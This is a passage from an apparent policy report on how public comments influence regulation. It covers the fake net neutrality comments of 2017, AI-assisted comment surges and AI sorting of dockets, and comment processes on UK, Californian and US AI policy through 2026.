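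But party control doesn't explain why the same Democratic majority that proposed fairly weak rules in May 2014 adopted strict ones nine months later. The comments may have caused the change, and Wheeler credited them. President Obama may also have caused it by publicly calling for reclassification in November 2014, after the comment period had closed. The court ruling was another reason to reclassify, because a flat ban on fast lanes needed the stronger legal basis. The comments may also have influenced the president, in which case they worked through political pressure and it makes little sense to ask whether he or the comments mattered more.

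Even on the most generous reading, the public did not defeat large firms on its own in the 2015 decision. Wheeler's list of those the FCC had heard from begins with start-ups and "world-leading tech companies", some of which would have had to pay for fast lanes. In Wilson's terms, the decision was partly interest-group politics, with one rich industry against another.

India is the clearest example of a regulator not deciding by the number of comments. TRAI ruled for the side that had sent fewer messages in the consultation it was deciding, and objected that the larger side's messages did not address its questions. The NIH treated the 30,000 comments against stem-cell research in much the same way. TRAI may also have already leaned towards net neutrality after the first wave of emails and found the form letters easy to dismiss.

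### Nearly 18 million fake comments

The 2017 docket looked suspicious before anyone investigated it. Pew grouped near-identical texts and found that only 6 per cent of the comments were unique. Seven texts accounted for 38 per cent of the comments; the most common of these supported net neutrality and the other six opposed it. Almost 7,500 comments were submitted under the name "The Internet". More than half used a temporary or duplicate email address. The FCC's website was supposed to check addresses, but only 3 per cent of the comments had definitely passed the check.

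On 19 July, 475,482 comments arrived in the same second, nearly all in favour of net neutrality. An advocacy group can collect messages from real supporters and upload them together, so this need not mean fraud. Pew acknowledged that bulk filing is not inherently wrong. Fight for the Future's *The FCC sabotaged its own public comments process* (2017) still accused Pew of confusing grassroots campaigning with deliberate fraud.

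An investigation by the New York Attorney General, Letitia James, did more to separate the two. Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*, reports its finding that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments were fake. They came from both sides:

| Source | Position | Fake comments |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing firms working for Broadband for America, an industry group | Repeal the rules | More than 8.5 million |
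| A 19-year-old student in California | Keep the rules | More than 7.7 million |
| Unknown, often with postal addresses outside the US | Keep the rules | More than 1.6 million |

Slightly more than half of the fake comments in 2017 supported net neutrality. Without the fakes, about four million comments remain, roughly as many as the FCC received in 2014. The attorney general's findings concern only 2017, but the Technology Policy Institute's *Critiques of 2017 FCC Comment Process Also Apply to 2014* argues that the 2014 docket had similar problems.

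Broadband for America, whose members include AT&T and Comcast, spent $4.2 million, or about 50 cents per fake comment. According to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021), the group hired six lead generators, firms that collect consumers' contact details for marketing. They were supposed to recruit real supporters with prizes such as gift cards. Instead they used names and addresses they already had and claimed those people had agreed to take part. One used personal details that thieves had stolen and posted online. The firms also produced half a million fake letters to Congress.

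The student needed no budget on that scale, only automated software and invented names.

The attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud, but criticised the campaign's organisers for ignoring warning signs and hiding the industry's role. Three of the lead generators agreed to pay $4.4 million, slightly more than the campaign had cost. Some of the firms had also submitted more than a million comments and messages to other federal rulemakings and officials.

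According to internal documents, the industry-funded campaign was meant to give Pai "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. EPA's administrator had drawn the same kind of political cover from comments on the Waters of the United States rule, but this time most of the supporters had never agreed to write.

#### Did the fakes matter?

In letters to senators about the net neutrality repeal, FCC Chairman Ajit Pai wrote that the agency does not make policy "merely by tallying the comments", gives no extra weight to a comment because of who sent it, and has never required commenters to prove their identity (FCC, 2018). The repeal order did not cite any comment that only declared support or opposition. When people complained that someone had used their name, the FCC invited them to file a statement saying so in the public record.

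The docket gives Pai some support. *DOCKET*, the paper on AI tools for commenters, notes that the FCC, unusually, cited individual comments by number. An earlier study that *DOCKET* uses as a benchmark traced about 1,200 matches between those comments and the FCC's responses. Even if the FCC answered many more without citing them, it was clearly working from a small fraction of the comments.

In *FCC Commissioner Rosenworcel Statement on Federal Register Publication of Net Neutrality Repeal*, Jessica Rosenworcel, a commissioner who opposed the repeal, accused the FCC of ignoring stolen identities and giving "short shrift" to what Americans believed.

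The dispute over fake net neutrality comments concerned two possible harms, one to the FCC's legal reasoning and one to people who commented honestly. A comment that says only "repeal the rules" under a false name does not damage the legal reasoning, because the FCC did not have to answer it specifically. It does harm everyone who wrote honestly in the hope that numbers would count, because the FCC could no longer have used the total to measure public opinion even if it had wanted to.

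In 2015 the FCC celebrated the number of commenters, and in 2018 it explained that comment counts do not determine its decisions. Both positions are legally defensible, but they are hard to reconcile. If officials cite the total when it supports them and dismiss it when it does not, campaigners have good reason to keep inflating it.

### When a personal letter costs almost nothing

Investigators caught the fake comments of 2017 partly because they were crude. One batch was an early attempt at more convincing fakes, with 86,237 comments, no two the same, that all arrived in a single second. One attacked "Obama's policy to take over the web" and another "the previous administration's policy to control the Internet", and both then praised the free market in slightly different words. Anyone who read a few dozen would have noticed the pattern. Schneier (2021), in *AIs and Fake Comments*, warned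 that AI would remove this weakness by producing large numbers of comments that seem genuine.

The South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air quality in Southern California, proposed rules to move manufacturers from gas furnaces and water heaters towards electric ones, with fees on gas units sold beyond set targets. The district received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules. The Los Angeles Times reported that the email campaign had used CiviClick, a platform marketed as AI-powered. When officials contacted a small sample of the named senders, at least three replied that they had not written. In June 2025 the board voted 7 to 5 against the rules.

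Three denials show that something went wrong, but they are far too few to estimate how many of the 20,000 emails were false. The use of an AI-powered platform also doesn't prove that AI wrote each message. The margin was only two votes, so the emails could have decided the outcome, especially since most board members are local elected officials, who have more reason than career staff to worry about angry constituents. But businesses and local politicians also opposed the rules, and the board might have rejected them even without the emails.

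#### Surges in requests to governments

*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on AI-assisted messages to governments. The researchers looked for services where the public's use of AI had increased the number or complexity of requests sharply. Using AI models to help with the search, they listed 2,288 candidate services in 12 countries. They kept a case only if AI could plausibly have made requests easier, there was evidence that demand had changed, and an official or reputable outside source attributed the change to AI. This left 84 cases in 11 countries.

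Most of the cases involve courts, benefits, complaints and similar services, but some are consultations much like a US comment period, such as those on environmental assessments in Germany, local development plans in Britain and Japan's national energy plan. In 87 per cent of the cases, people used AI to write text and handled the rest of the process themselves. Most acted in good faith, but a few cases were organised attacks, including mass challenges to voters' registrations in the US.

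Requests became longer or more complicated in 90 per cent of the cases and more numerous in 60 per cent, with half showing both changes. Some letters in German social court cases ran to more than 4,000 pages. For a US agency, new arguments take more work to handle than extra copies of old ones. A campaign that used AI to generate hundreds of technical objections could overwhelm officials as Wagner describes industry submissions doing, without the industry's budget.

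The dataset cannot show how common such surges are or how much of any surge AI caused. Schmitz and colleagues looked only for positive cases, and only 25 of the 84 have figures over time. Some of those increases began before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Officials can also be wrong about what is AI-written. They are more likely to notice AI in a long letter than in a short form, which may partly explain why long texts dominate the cases. Schmitz and colleagues consider the strain modest so far, even compared with earlier mass comment campaigns.

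#### Why cheaper letters carry less information

Judge-Lord argued for taking campaigns seriously because officials learn from them how many people care and how strongly. What officials can learn depends on how much effort a letter takes. Suppose a city proposes two rules, and each would annoy 20,000 residents. Rule A would seriously hurt 5,000 of them, and rule B only 500. If a personal letter takes half an hour, only residents with a serious grievance will write one, so rule A will draw more letters. If they only have to click a button, all 20,000 will respond to each rule, and the counts will be the same.

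| How people write | Letters about rule A | Letters about rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Each person spends half an hour | 5,000 | 500 |
| AI writes a personal-looking letter after one click | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| A vendor invents the senders | As many as the client wants | As many as the client wants |

When letters take effort, the city can see that rule A is the bigger problem. With one-click letters, it receives far more mail but can no longer tell which rule is worse.

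For decades, form letters have been almost as easy to produce as AI-written letters are now, but officials could recognise and discount them. A letter in someone's own words still suggested that a real person had made an effort. AI weakens that evidence without providing a substitute. Honest writers lose the most, because officials may start to suspect every well-written letter from a stranger.

If someone reports in a comment that a safety device disrupts insulin pumps, the agency can test the claim regardless of who or what wrote it. Easily generated text therefore weakens the view that the number of comments creates political pressure more than it weakens the view that agencies respond to reasons. It should also make participation that takes more effort, such as taking a day off work to speak at a hearing, more persuasive.

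### Can AI help people write better comments?

There is a good case for letting people use AI to comment, since it could reduce the disadvantage that Farina and colleagues conceded ordinary people face. An AI model can explain a 200-page proposal in plain language, find the provision that affects a particular person, and turn a complaint into an argument that the agency has to answer. Schmitz and colleagues also consider easier access to government a benefit and the surges a side effect to manage.

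How much this helps depends on what the person contributes. *DOCKET* tested AI models on 558 real rulemakings by giving them each proposal and asking how it should change. The models imitated the style of public comments well, but only 18 to 30 per cent of their claims, depending on the model, matched a real commenter's argument. Their comments covered nearly the whole proposal, while people concentrated on the few provisions they cared about.

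The models' comments were also much milder than people's. In GPT-5 mini's comments, 5.1 per cent of claims opposed a proposal outright, compared with 30.4 per cent in human comments. Sixty per cent of its claims were about procedure, compared with 16 per cent for humans, and hardly any were based on experience. For most models, the claims agreed most often with comments from government bodies and least often with those from labour unions. Telling a model to write as a particular kind of commenter had little effect on these patterns.

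A low match with human comments isn't necessarily a fault, because an agency gains more from a sound new argument than from one it has already read 50 times. The test did not measure whether the models' new points were good. It also didn't include the newest models; the strongest was GPT-5, from 2025. Still, the results make it likely that people who ask AI to "write a comment on this rule" and add nothing of their own will send something fluent, moderate and generic.

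A better use of AI models is to help people put what they know into their comments. In a docket on which foods shops must stock to accept food stamps, a convenience store worker objected to a minimum number of items on display because fresh food would spoil. An AI model could have prompted the worker for how much the shop throws away in a week and what that costs, then put the figures in the letter. Those figures could not have come from the text of the proposal, and the department could have checked them against its own estimate of the rule's costs.

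### Checking names and grouping copies

After the 2017 scandal, James recommended that agencies block unauthorised automated bulk submissions and hold advocacy groups and their vendors responsible for comments they submit on other people's behalf. She also recommended that groups confirm people's consent and that legislators strengthen the laws against deceptive comments. ACUS, in advice issued the same year as James's, suggested using tools to distinguish people from bots and software to group duplicates, and posting one example of an identical comment instead of every copy. It also recommended letting people have a comment removed or made anonymous if someone else had filed it under their name.

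Identity checks would have stopped much of the 2017 fraud and would let an agency limit how many comments each person can send. But Schmitz and colleagues point out that every added step deters some genuine users, particularly poorer people and those less comfortable online. CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep out bots, no longer do so reliably. Identity checks also don't stop a real person from submitting 4,000 pages, or show whether a commenter cares about the rule or clicked once and forgot about it. The bulk submission tool that GSA closed in 2025 did check the groups that used it, so closing it also removed a safeguard.

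Agencies could reasonably limit strict identity checks to cases where they plan to use the comment counts. Before an official tells Congress that 87 per cent of commenters support a rule, for example, someone should confirm that those commenters are real people. A test result or a legal argument, however, is just as useful from an anonymous sender.

Other governments have used cruder methods. Japanese authorities blocked submissions from certain internet addresses during the consultation on the energy plan, and officials in both Japan and Germany dismissed consultation responses in batches. Dismissing responses in batches saves time but also discards any useful ones among them.

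Software can easily group duplicate comments when supporters copy a template, but two AI-written letters can make the same point without sharing a sentence. Agencies then have to group comments by meaning, and they are turning to AI to do it. According to *DOCKET*, at least seven federal agencies report using AI to help analyse comments.

### How reliable is AI sorting?

In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) illustrates the present system's problems with the 2024 soot standard, where changing one number took three years and a 200-page explanation. He argues optimistically that AI could process the comments for the agency and also let courts, Congress and the public question the record afterwards at little cost. This later questioning matters as much as the processing, because an outsider with the same tools could find an argument that officials had missed.

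The best test of the sorting is *When Models Disagree* (Najera, Moon and colleagues, 2026), which gave the food stamp docket's 1,260 comments to four AI models. The models were good at telling support from opposition, and agreed with human readers on 91 to 96 per cent of a sample of 150. They were much worse at identifying a comment's main argument. Choosing from 17 categories that nutrition experts had drawn up, they agreed with the human readers 41 to 70 per cent of the time.

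Without the list, the four models agreed on the main theme of only 1.4 per cent of the comments. Their labels for the convenience store worker's letter included "small store burden", "inventory waste" and "small business impact". All of these are fair, but an official who sees "small business impact" may file the letter with hundreds of general complaints and miss its claim about spoiled food, which "inventory waste" would have made clear. The choice of model can affect which arguments reach the people who decide.

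These figures come from a single docket, and human readers would not agree perfectly either. One person labelled 40 of the comments, then changed more than half of those answers after seeing the models' labels. Some of the labels counted as model errors are probably reasonable alternatives.

AI does better at other tasks, such as matching comments with agencies' responses. *DOCKET* used it for this and recovered 88 per cent of the matches that the earlier study had found in the 2017 net neutrality docket. However, matching a comment to a known response is easier than deciding what the comment is about, and the method performed poorly at several agencies where it had few examples to learn from.

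AI is most reliable at sorting comments into "for" and "against", which the law lets agencies ignore, and least reliable at identifying arguments, which agencies may have to answer. Missing an argument can also be more serious than miscounting support. Misreading a thousand form letters as support changes a percentage, while missing the only letter about insulin pumps could leave a gap in the agency's reasoning that a court would find.

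Caputo would require agencies to keep a file on each AI system they use, recording its purpose, tests and versions, so that judges can examine it. Najera and colleagues propose running several models on the same comments and sending the ones they disagree about to a person. This is a sensible precaution, but officials would still have had to read almost 900 of the 1,260 comments, because all four models agreed fully on only 30 per cent of them, even with the experts' list of categories.

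## What comments have done to AI policy so far

Since 2024, governments have put several AI policies out for public comment or planned to do so. Two affected very large numbers of people: a British plan to let AI developers train on copyrighted work, and Californian rules on businesses' use of software to make decisions. Others would have applied to a few AI developers, chip exporters or government suppliers. Officials narrowed or abandoned most of these policies, but in several cases the comments came too late to be the cause or coincided with stronger pressure.

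### The UK's plan for copyright and AI training

Developers train AI models on billions of texts, pictures and recordings, many of them copyrighted. In December 2024 the UK government asked the public whether developers should need the owners' permission. It set out four options and said it preferred the one that would let developers use copyrighted work unless its owner opted out.

The UK government's *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress* (2025) gives the preferences of the roughly 10,000 people and organisations that answered online:

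| Option | Support |
|---|---|
| Require a licence in all cases | 88% |
| Leave the law as it is | 7% |
| Let developers use work unless the owner opts out (the government's preference) | 3% |
| Let developers use work, with no opt-out | 0.5% |
| No preference given | 1.5% |

The government received 11,520 responses, including emails. About 80 officials read them all, because the government had promised to analyse them without AI. More than 3,000 responses followed templates written by campaigning organisations. Even if all of these opposed the preferred option, discarding them would have left it with only 4 or 5 per cent of the remaining online responses.

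These percentages describe the people who responded, not the British public. Creators and their industries sent most of the responses. Most respondents from technology companies wanted a copyright exception, with or without an opt-out.

On 18 March 2026 the UK government dropped its preference for the opt-out plan. The government's *Copyright and AI Progress* (2026) records the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, telling Parliament that most of the creative industries had overwhelmingly rejected the plan. "We have listened," she said, and the government "no longer has a preferred option".

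The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published the same day, gives other reasons. Officials did not know whether changing the law would attract much investment in AI, or how a broad exception would affect the market for licences. Courts and governments elsewhere were still working out their own approaches. Some AI developers and researchers had also objected to the opt-out because it would be stricter than the rules in competing countries and so might not bring AI companies to Britain. The evidence for the plan was therefore weak, and few people on either side were keen to defend it.

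#### Peers, pop stars and a data bill

Ministers were also losing votes in Parliament. While the consultation was open, copyright became a main subject of debate on a bill about data use. Members of the House of Lords wanted AI companies to disclose which copyrighted works they used, and Elton John, Paul McCartney and Dua Lipa joined the wider protest against the government's approach. The BBC's *Government AI copyright plan suffers fourth House of Lords defeat* reports that the government lost one of the votes by 242 to 116.

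The elected House of Commons, where the government had a majority, rejected the disclosure rule each time. The two houses settled in June 2025. According to Hogan Lovells' *UK Data (Use and Access) Bill copyright clauses finally agreed*, the bill passed without the rule but required the government to publish an economic assessment and a report on the use of copyrighted work in AI within nine months. The report, in which ministers gave up their plan, was therefore a concession to Parliament. Before it appeared, Kendall admitted to a committee that the opt-out was "not a terribly popular preferred option", as Pinsent Masons reported.

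The responses, the protests and the votes in the Lords came largely from one movement, so nobody can say what the 11,520 responses would have achieved alone. The responses gave ministers a figure that was hard to dispute, and peers set a deadline for dealing with it.

The creative industries, which Kendall valued at £146 billion a year, have unions, trade associations and famous members, so, as with net neutrality, this was not a contest between ordinary people and big companies. Under the plan, individual writers and musicians would also have had to opt out to keep control of their work, which gave them a more practical reason to respond than people usually have when a rule binds somebody else.

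#### What the creators got

The creators stopped the change they feared, but they did not get the licensing requirement that 88 per cent had asked for. The law stayed as it was, which 7 per cent had chosen. The existing law already favours creators in one respect. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Manchester Creative Industries AI Summit* (2026), the government's report concluded that several stages of AI development are likely to infringe copyright if a company carries them out in the UK without permission. But the largest developers mostly train their models abroad, and the courts have not settled whether bringing such a model into the UK infringes copyright.

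The government has been slow to replace the plan. On 13 October 2026 the chair of a parliamentary committee complained, in the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), that ministers had not yet said what regulatory action they intended to take. She also asked when they would begin the consultation they had promised for that summer on AI copies of people's voices and faces. The prime minister had changed in July, and the chair could not tell which minister was now responsible.

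The government gave up relatively little by dropping the opt-out, since it had never drafted a law to introduce it. The US Commerce Department also gave up little in 2006 when it abandoned ideas about foreign researchers that it had never formally proposed. California's regulator had more to give up, because it had already written detailed rules.

### California's rules on automated decisions

In November 2024 the California Privacy Protection Agency proposed rules for businesses that use software to make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire or lend to. Businesses would have to tell people about the software, explain how it works and often let them opt out. The proposed rules also covered cybersecurity audits and assessments of privacy risks.

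The first round of comments brought in 630 comments with 1,664 pages of feedback, according to Wilson Sonsini's *CPPA Board Grapples with Public Concerns* (2025). The agency published a much narrower version in May 2025 and adopted it in July. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* lists the changes, of which these are some of the most important:

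| Subject | First draft | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| Software covered | Tools that replace human decisions or substantially help people make them | Only tools that replace human decisions |
| Important decisions | Included insurance, criminal justice and essential goods and services | Left these out |
| When a business must assess the risks of profiling | Included profiling for targeted advertising and observing people in public places | Dropped both, but covers profiling based on visits to sensitive places such as clinics |
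| What the agency receives | A shortened version of each risk assessment | Basic figures and a certification under penalty of perjury, with full reports on request |

The change in the first row probably matters most. If an employer's software ranks 500 job applicants and a manager interviews the top ten, the draft would probably have covered the software, since it does much of the choosing. The final rules don't cover it if the manager understands the ranking, has the authority to overrule it and looks at other relevant information.

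#### How much did the comments do?

The agency says it made this change because commenters asked for a definition closer to those in other jurisdictions. Comments also helped it decide which places to treat as sensitive, so businesses were not the only ones to gain. The agency gives a different reason for leaving out insurance and criminal justice, saying that covering fewer decisions makes the rules simpler for businesses to carry out.

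Meanwhile, politicians had been pressing the agency to retreat. On 19 February 2025, the last day for comments, 18 state legislators filed a letter pointing out that the legislature had considered many AI bills of its own (Members of the California Legislature, *Public Comment on ADMT Regulations*, 2025). EPIC's *CCPA Open Letter* (2025), which supported the rules, says the legislators demanded a complete redraft. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Recruited to Fight Privacy Agency’s AI Rule* (2025) reports that the lead signer later confirmed that the California Chamber of Commerce, a business group, had drafted the legislators' letter.

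In Judge-Lord's indirect path, an organised public influences the agency through legislators. Here a lobby group went to the legislators itself, and the result entered the docket as a public comment. A count of comments would have given it the same weight as a letter from one shopkeeper.

Governor Gavin Newsom also wrote to the agency's board, urging it to scale back the rules, according to KQED's *Newsom Signals to California Privacy Watchdog That He’s on Big Tech’s Side*. Board member Alastair Mactaggart took up the commenters' concerns, and members argued about the risk of lawsuits. The chair, Jennifer Urban, objected that the discussion itself invited people to "come and sue us", however weak their claim, according to IAPP's *CPPA trims requirements from proposed ADMT rules*.

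The second round of comments gives a little evidence of how much each of these influences mattered. National Law Review's *California Privacy Regulator Moves to Finalize Long-Awaited CCPA Regulations* counts 70 commenters and more than 575 pages. Labour and consumer groups called the new version a serious retreat from protecting workers. The agency reviewed all the comments and made no further substantive changes.

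Political pressure seems to have been much of the reason the agency retreated from its first draft, though the comments seem to have supplied the wording of the changes. The critics of that draft had the backing of a governor and 18 legislators. The critics of the second draft, who came from the other side, had no comparable support and won nothing. They may also have failed because their arguments were weaker, or because any real change would probably have required another comment period.

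### Rules for a few developers and chip exporters

Rules on the most capable AI models and the chips behind them apply to far fewer companies than California's rules do. Judging from the dates, public comments do not appear to have decided the outcome of any of the Commerce Department's three attempts to make such rules.

The first came in September 2024, when the department proposed that companies report to it on how they train and secure their largest models and on the results of their safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters would also have to report. The department expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies. Because this was an ordinary proposal with a 30-day comment period, it could have tested whether comments affect a routine AI rule, which the Fable 5 order was too hurried to do. But the proposal rested on an order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked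 on 20 January 2025. The department had not issued a final rule by then, so it had never had to answer the comments.

#### A comment deadline nobody needed

The second attempt was an interim final rule on AI chip exports, published five days before President Biden left office. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to send advanced chips to any country, subject to exceptions. It also put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control for the first time. The Commerce Department wanted to stop rivals such as China from getting the chips or weights, either directly or through buyers in third countries, while letting trusted foreign companies keep using American technology.

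The rule took effect on 13 January, but companies did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May. The department said the delay would give them time to comment first. But comments were also due on 15 May, so the department could not have considered the last ones before companies had to comply.

That overlap never mattered, because on 13 May, with two days left for comments, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. According to Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*, critics thought the restrictions were too broad and feared that foreign competitors would supply the customers American companies had to turn away. The law firm thinks the department accepted this argument, at least for the time being.

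Some of those critics may have made the argument in comments, but they had other ways to make it, and the department evidently did not need to see all the comments. News outlets noted that the announcement coincided with President Trump's visit to the United Arab Emirates and a plan for a huge AI data centre there, reportedly involving hundreds of thousands of American chips. The new president wanted to sell more chips abroad, which gave him a reason to drop the rule regardless of the comments.

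On the same day, the department issued three guidance documents without asking for comments. In one, it warned exporters that they might need a licence to supply chips for training AI models on behalf of Chinese customers, if they knew that the models might serve military intelligence or help build weapons of mass destruction. Companies therefore had to start checking their customers more carefully at once. The department did not explain what would happen to the controls on model weights. Morrison Foerster reported that the department meant to avoid long comment periods in future and go straight to interim final or final rules.

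#### A draft the public never saw

The third attempt was a replacement for the chip rule. The department sent a draft to OIRA for review in February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March without giving a reason, as Freifeld reported for Reuters. Under one version, foreign countries might have had to invest in American data centres or give security guarantees before they could buy 200,000 chips or more. A week before the withdrawal, the department had promised that its new rules would not resemble the "burdensome" ones it was replacing, but people who knew the draft told Reuters that it also seemed quite burdensome.

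A former official blamed disagreement within the administration about how to reconcile global dominance in AI with national security. Other agencies had seen the draft and could object to it. Companies may have lobbied them, but there was no public docket to check for evidence.

This fits the claim that when a rule affects few parties, officials settle it outside the docket, but it is weak evidence that those parties get what they want. Ten months after chip exporters were freed from the 2025 rule, the same administration was considering another set of heavy conditions. Freifeld describes a disagreement among officials who all had access to the draft.

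### A purchasing clause for AI suppliers

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs regulations.gov, also arranges contracts that other government agencies use to buy technology. In 2026 it drafted a standard clause for companies that sell AI under those contracts. After it held a listening session and revised the draft, it received more than 75 further comments, according to FedScoop's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*.

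Much of the dispute is about models that the supplier did not make. Suppose a contractor sells the government a search tool that runs on a free, downloadable model. The clause would require the contractor to pass its duties on to the model's publisher. The publisher may have no relationship with the government and never see its data, in which case it could not carry out those duties. If the contractor keeps the duties, it will be responsible for a model it does not control.

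The companies agreed that the clause was unworkable, but each wanted the burden to fall somewhere else. Nvidia, which makes AI chips and promotes open models, argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". That would tend to place the obligations on whoever handles the government's data. Palantir, which runs data platforms for the government, called it irrational to hold a platform provider responsible for other people's models. It asked the agency to withdraw the clause, arguing that the agency had no power to impose a rule on the whole government.

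Four civil-society groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, objected to a different part of the clause, the requirement that language models follow "unbiased AI principles", such as being neutral and nonpartisan. The groups argued that this was technically impossible and that any administration could use it against views it disliked. They welcomed the removal of the earlier draft's specific reference to diversity, equity and inclusion, but wanted the whole requirement dropped.

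As is common in such revisions, the agency clarified its definitions and kept its main requirements. A company that dislikes an ordinary rule must obey it or sue, but here a supplier can also refuse to sell. Microsoft warned that the terms might deter companies from selling AI to the government at all. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, predicted that agencies would buy through other channels, leaving the General Services Administration with less to offer.

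If the agency gives way on third-party models, the suppliers' threat will be one likely reason. In that case, 75 comments from suppliers will have had more influence than thousands from people with nothing to sell. The civil-society groups can make no such threat, so their objection is a better test of whether argument alone can change the clause.

### Ten thousand responses to an open question

In February 2025 the White House issued a request for information, asking for ideas for its AI Action Plan, a statement of what the federal government should do about AI. There was no draft plan to comment on. More than 10,000 people and organisations responded, far more than commented on California's binding rules.

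The plan, published in July 2025, aimed to speed up AI development, build data centres and power supplies, and promote American AI abroad. Large AI companies had asked for much of this in their responses. But President Trump had already ordered in January that the plan sustain American dominance in AI, so the plan may match their requests only because the companies and the president wanted similar things.

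Many creative workers wrote to oppose any copyright exception that would let developers train on their work without permission. Tran and colleagues, who study comments on AI policy, reproduce two nearly identical letters of this kind, one from an artist in the animation industry and the other from the owner of a small business with clients in entertainment. Both writers attack a recent demand by OpenAI and Google for "special carve outs in copyright law", and were probably responding to it. The plan recommended nothing on copyright, so it gave neither the creators the protection they wanted nor the companies their exception.

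In Britain, the same kind of people made the same complaint, and the government gave up its preferred option. British ministers had stated their preference and published how many people shared it, so they could hardly drop the subject without explanation. The White House had made no commitment, so it could leave the matter out.

An open request for comments also makes influence hard to detect, because there is no proposal to compare with the final text. Researchers would have to find ideas in the plan that commenters had suggested and no official had favoured before February 2025. Even then, those ideas could have reached the White House through a meeting or a newspaper.

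The plan did lead to attempts at binding policy, such as the chip-export draft titled "AI Action Plan Implementation", which the Commerce Department withdrew in March 2026. The public could comment at the stage that had no legal effect, but not on the draft that would have bound exporters.

### Who brings evidence to AI dockets?

Even where comments did not settle the outcome, they may have shaped what officials know about AI. Wagner's theory of information capture predicts that the companies with the most at stake will dominate that knowledge by submitting large amounts of technical material. Tran and colleagues tested part of this prediction on 40 federal AI dockets from ten agencies, a mix of requests for information and proposals. They chose only dockets that had led to a government response, such as guidance or a report.

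The dockets contained 13,698 comments. Tran and colleagues removed 10,452 because they were shorter than two pages, and most of these came from individuals. They also removed copies from comment campaigns and files they could not read. That left 2,664 substantive comments. An AI model then extracted every source the comments cited, and the researchers checked its output against about 107 comments that people had labelled by hand.

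The table compares comments of the same length. A typical business comment cited about four sources.

| Commenter | Number of citations, compared with a business |
|---|---|
| University | 2.4 times as many |
| Civil-society group | 2.3 times as many |
| Government body | 2.2 times as many |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 times as many |
| Individual | 0.6 times as many |

The gap was widest for research articles. Universities cited about eight times as many as businesses did, and civil-society groups cited more than three times as many. Businesses relied mainly on websites, a category that ranges from technical reports to company blogs.

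Tran and colleagues conclude that comments alone provide little evidence of information capture in AI policy, since businesses do not flood the record with research. They add that this conflicts with the industry's calls for "evidence-based policymaking". They also acknowledge that AI companies have large advantages elsewhere, through lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress.

#### What a citation count leaves out

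This is evidence against the idea that companies know the science and everyone else has only opinions. It is an incomplete test of Wagner's theory, because her concern is the volume of what companies submit, and comparing comments of equal length removes most of the effect of volume. Businesses also filed more of the comments in the sample than any other group.

A citation count can miss the most valuable information a company gives officials, such as a chip maker's estimate of what a new security feature would cost or an AI developer's description of an unpublished safety test. Officials cannot easily check such claims, and their dependence on the company is a large part of what worries people about regulatory capture.

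Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual businesses did, and government documents more than twice as often. Tran and colleagues suspect that companies describe their experience while their associations make the legal case. If so, scoring a company apart from its association understates the industry's contribution to a docket. Judge-Lord objects to scoring form letters and legal briefs separately for the same reason.

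Of 779 commenters, 56 per cent also cited their own organisation's work at least once, and 38 of them made more than half of all such citations. These were 13 civil-society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. Tran and colleagues therefore think that any risk of capture through comments comes from a small set of organisations that keep introducing their own evidence, rather than from industry as a whole. An official reading several submissions from different dockets could mistake one group's work for a broad body of research.

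Much of the research was also very new, and about 42 per cent of the citations to research articles were to preprints, which had not yet been peer reviewed when the comment arrived. The share did not differ reliably between types of commenter. AI moves so fast that officials who waited for peer review could be left with findings about models nobody uses any more, but relying on preprints means they often have to judge a paper's quality themselves.

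Tran and colleagues measured the evidence that people supplied but could not test whether it influenced officials, because many of the 40 dockets have not yet led to a regulation. They also excluded short comments and campaign letters, which made up at least three quarters of the total, so their results cannot show whether those letters had any effect.

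## Could a comment campaign change a rule on releasing frontier AI models?

No federal rule yet sets conditions that a company must meet before releasing a frontier AI model, so campaigners have no docket to comment on. Whether one opens depends on which of several proposals becomes law, since some would create ordinary rulemakings and others would leave the decision to officials or a judge. If one does open, past cases suggest that comments could change the details of a safety rule for the largest developers. They might have more effect on a rule that kept ordinary people from using a model.

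### How the government could stop a model

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The order told agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' abilities in cyberattack and defence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A model that passes a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and its developer may choose to give the government up to 30 days with the model before releasing it to other trusted partners. The agencies had until 1 August to set the threshold.

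Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* (2026) quotes a clause saying that the order does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". Because the review is voluntary, the agencies have no duty to take comments on it. Outsiders also cannot argue that the threshold is too high or too low, because it is classified. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggests the review could become a foundation for stronger federal oversight. If Congress later made it compulsory, officials and developers would already have settled how it works.

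The main bill in Congress is the *FRONTIER Act*, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have to issue three sets of rules within 180 days of the bill becoming law. All rules under the Act would go through the notice-and-comment procedure.

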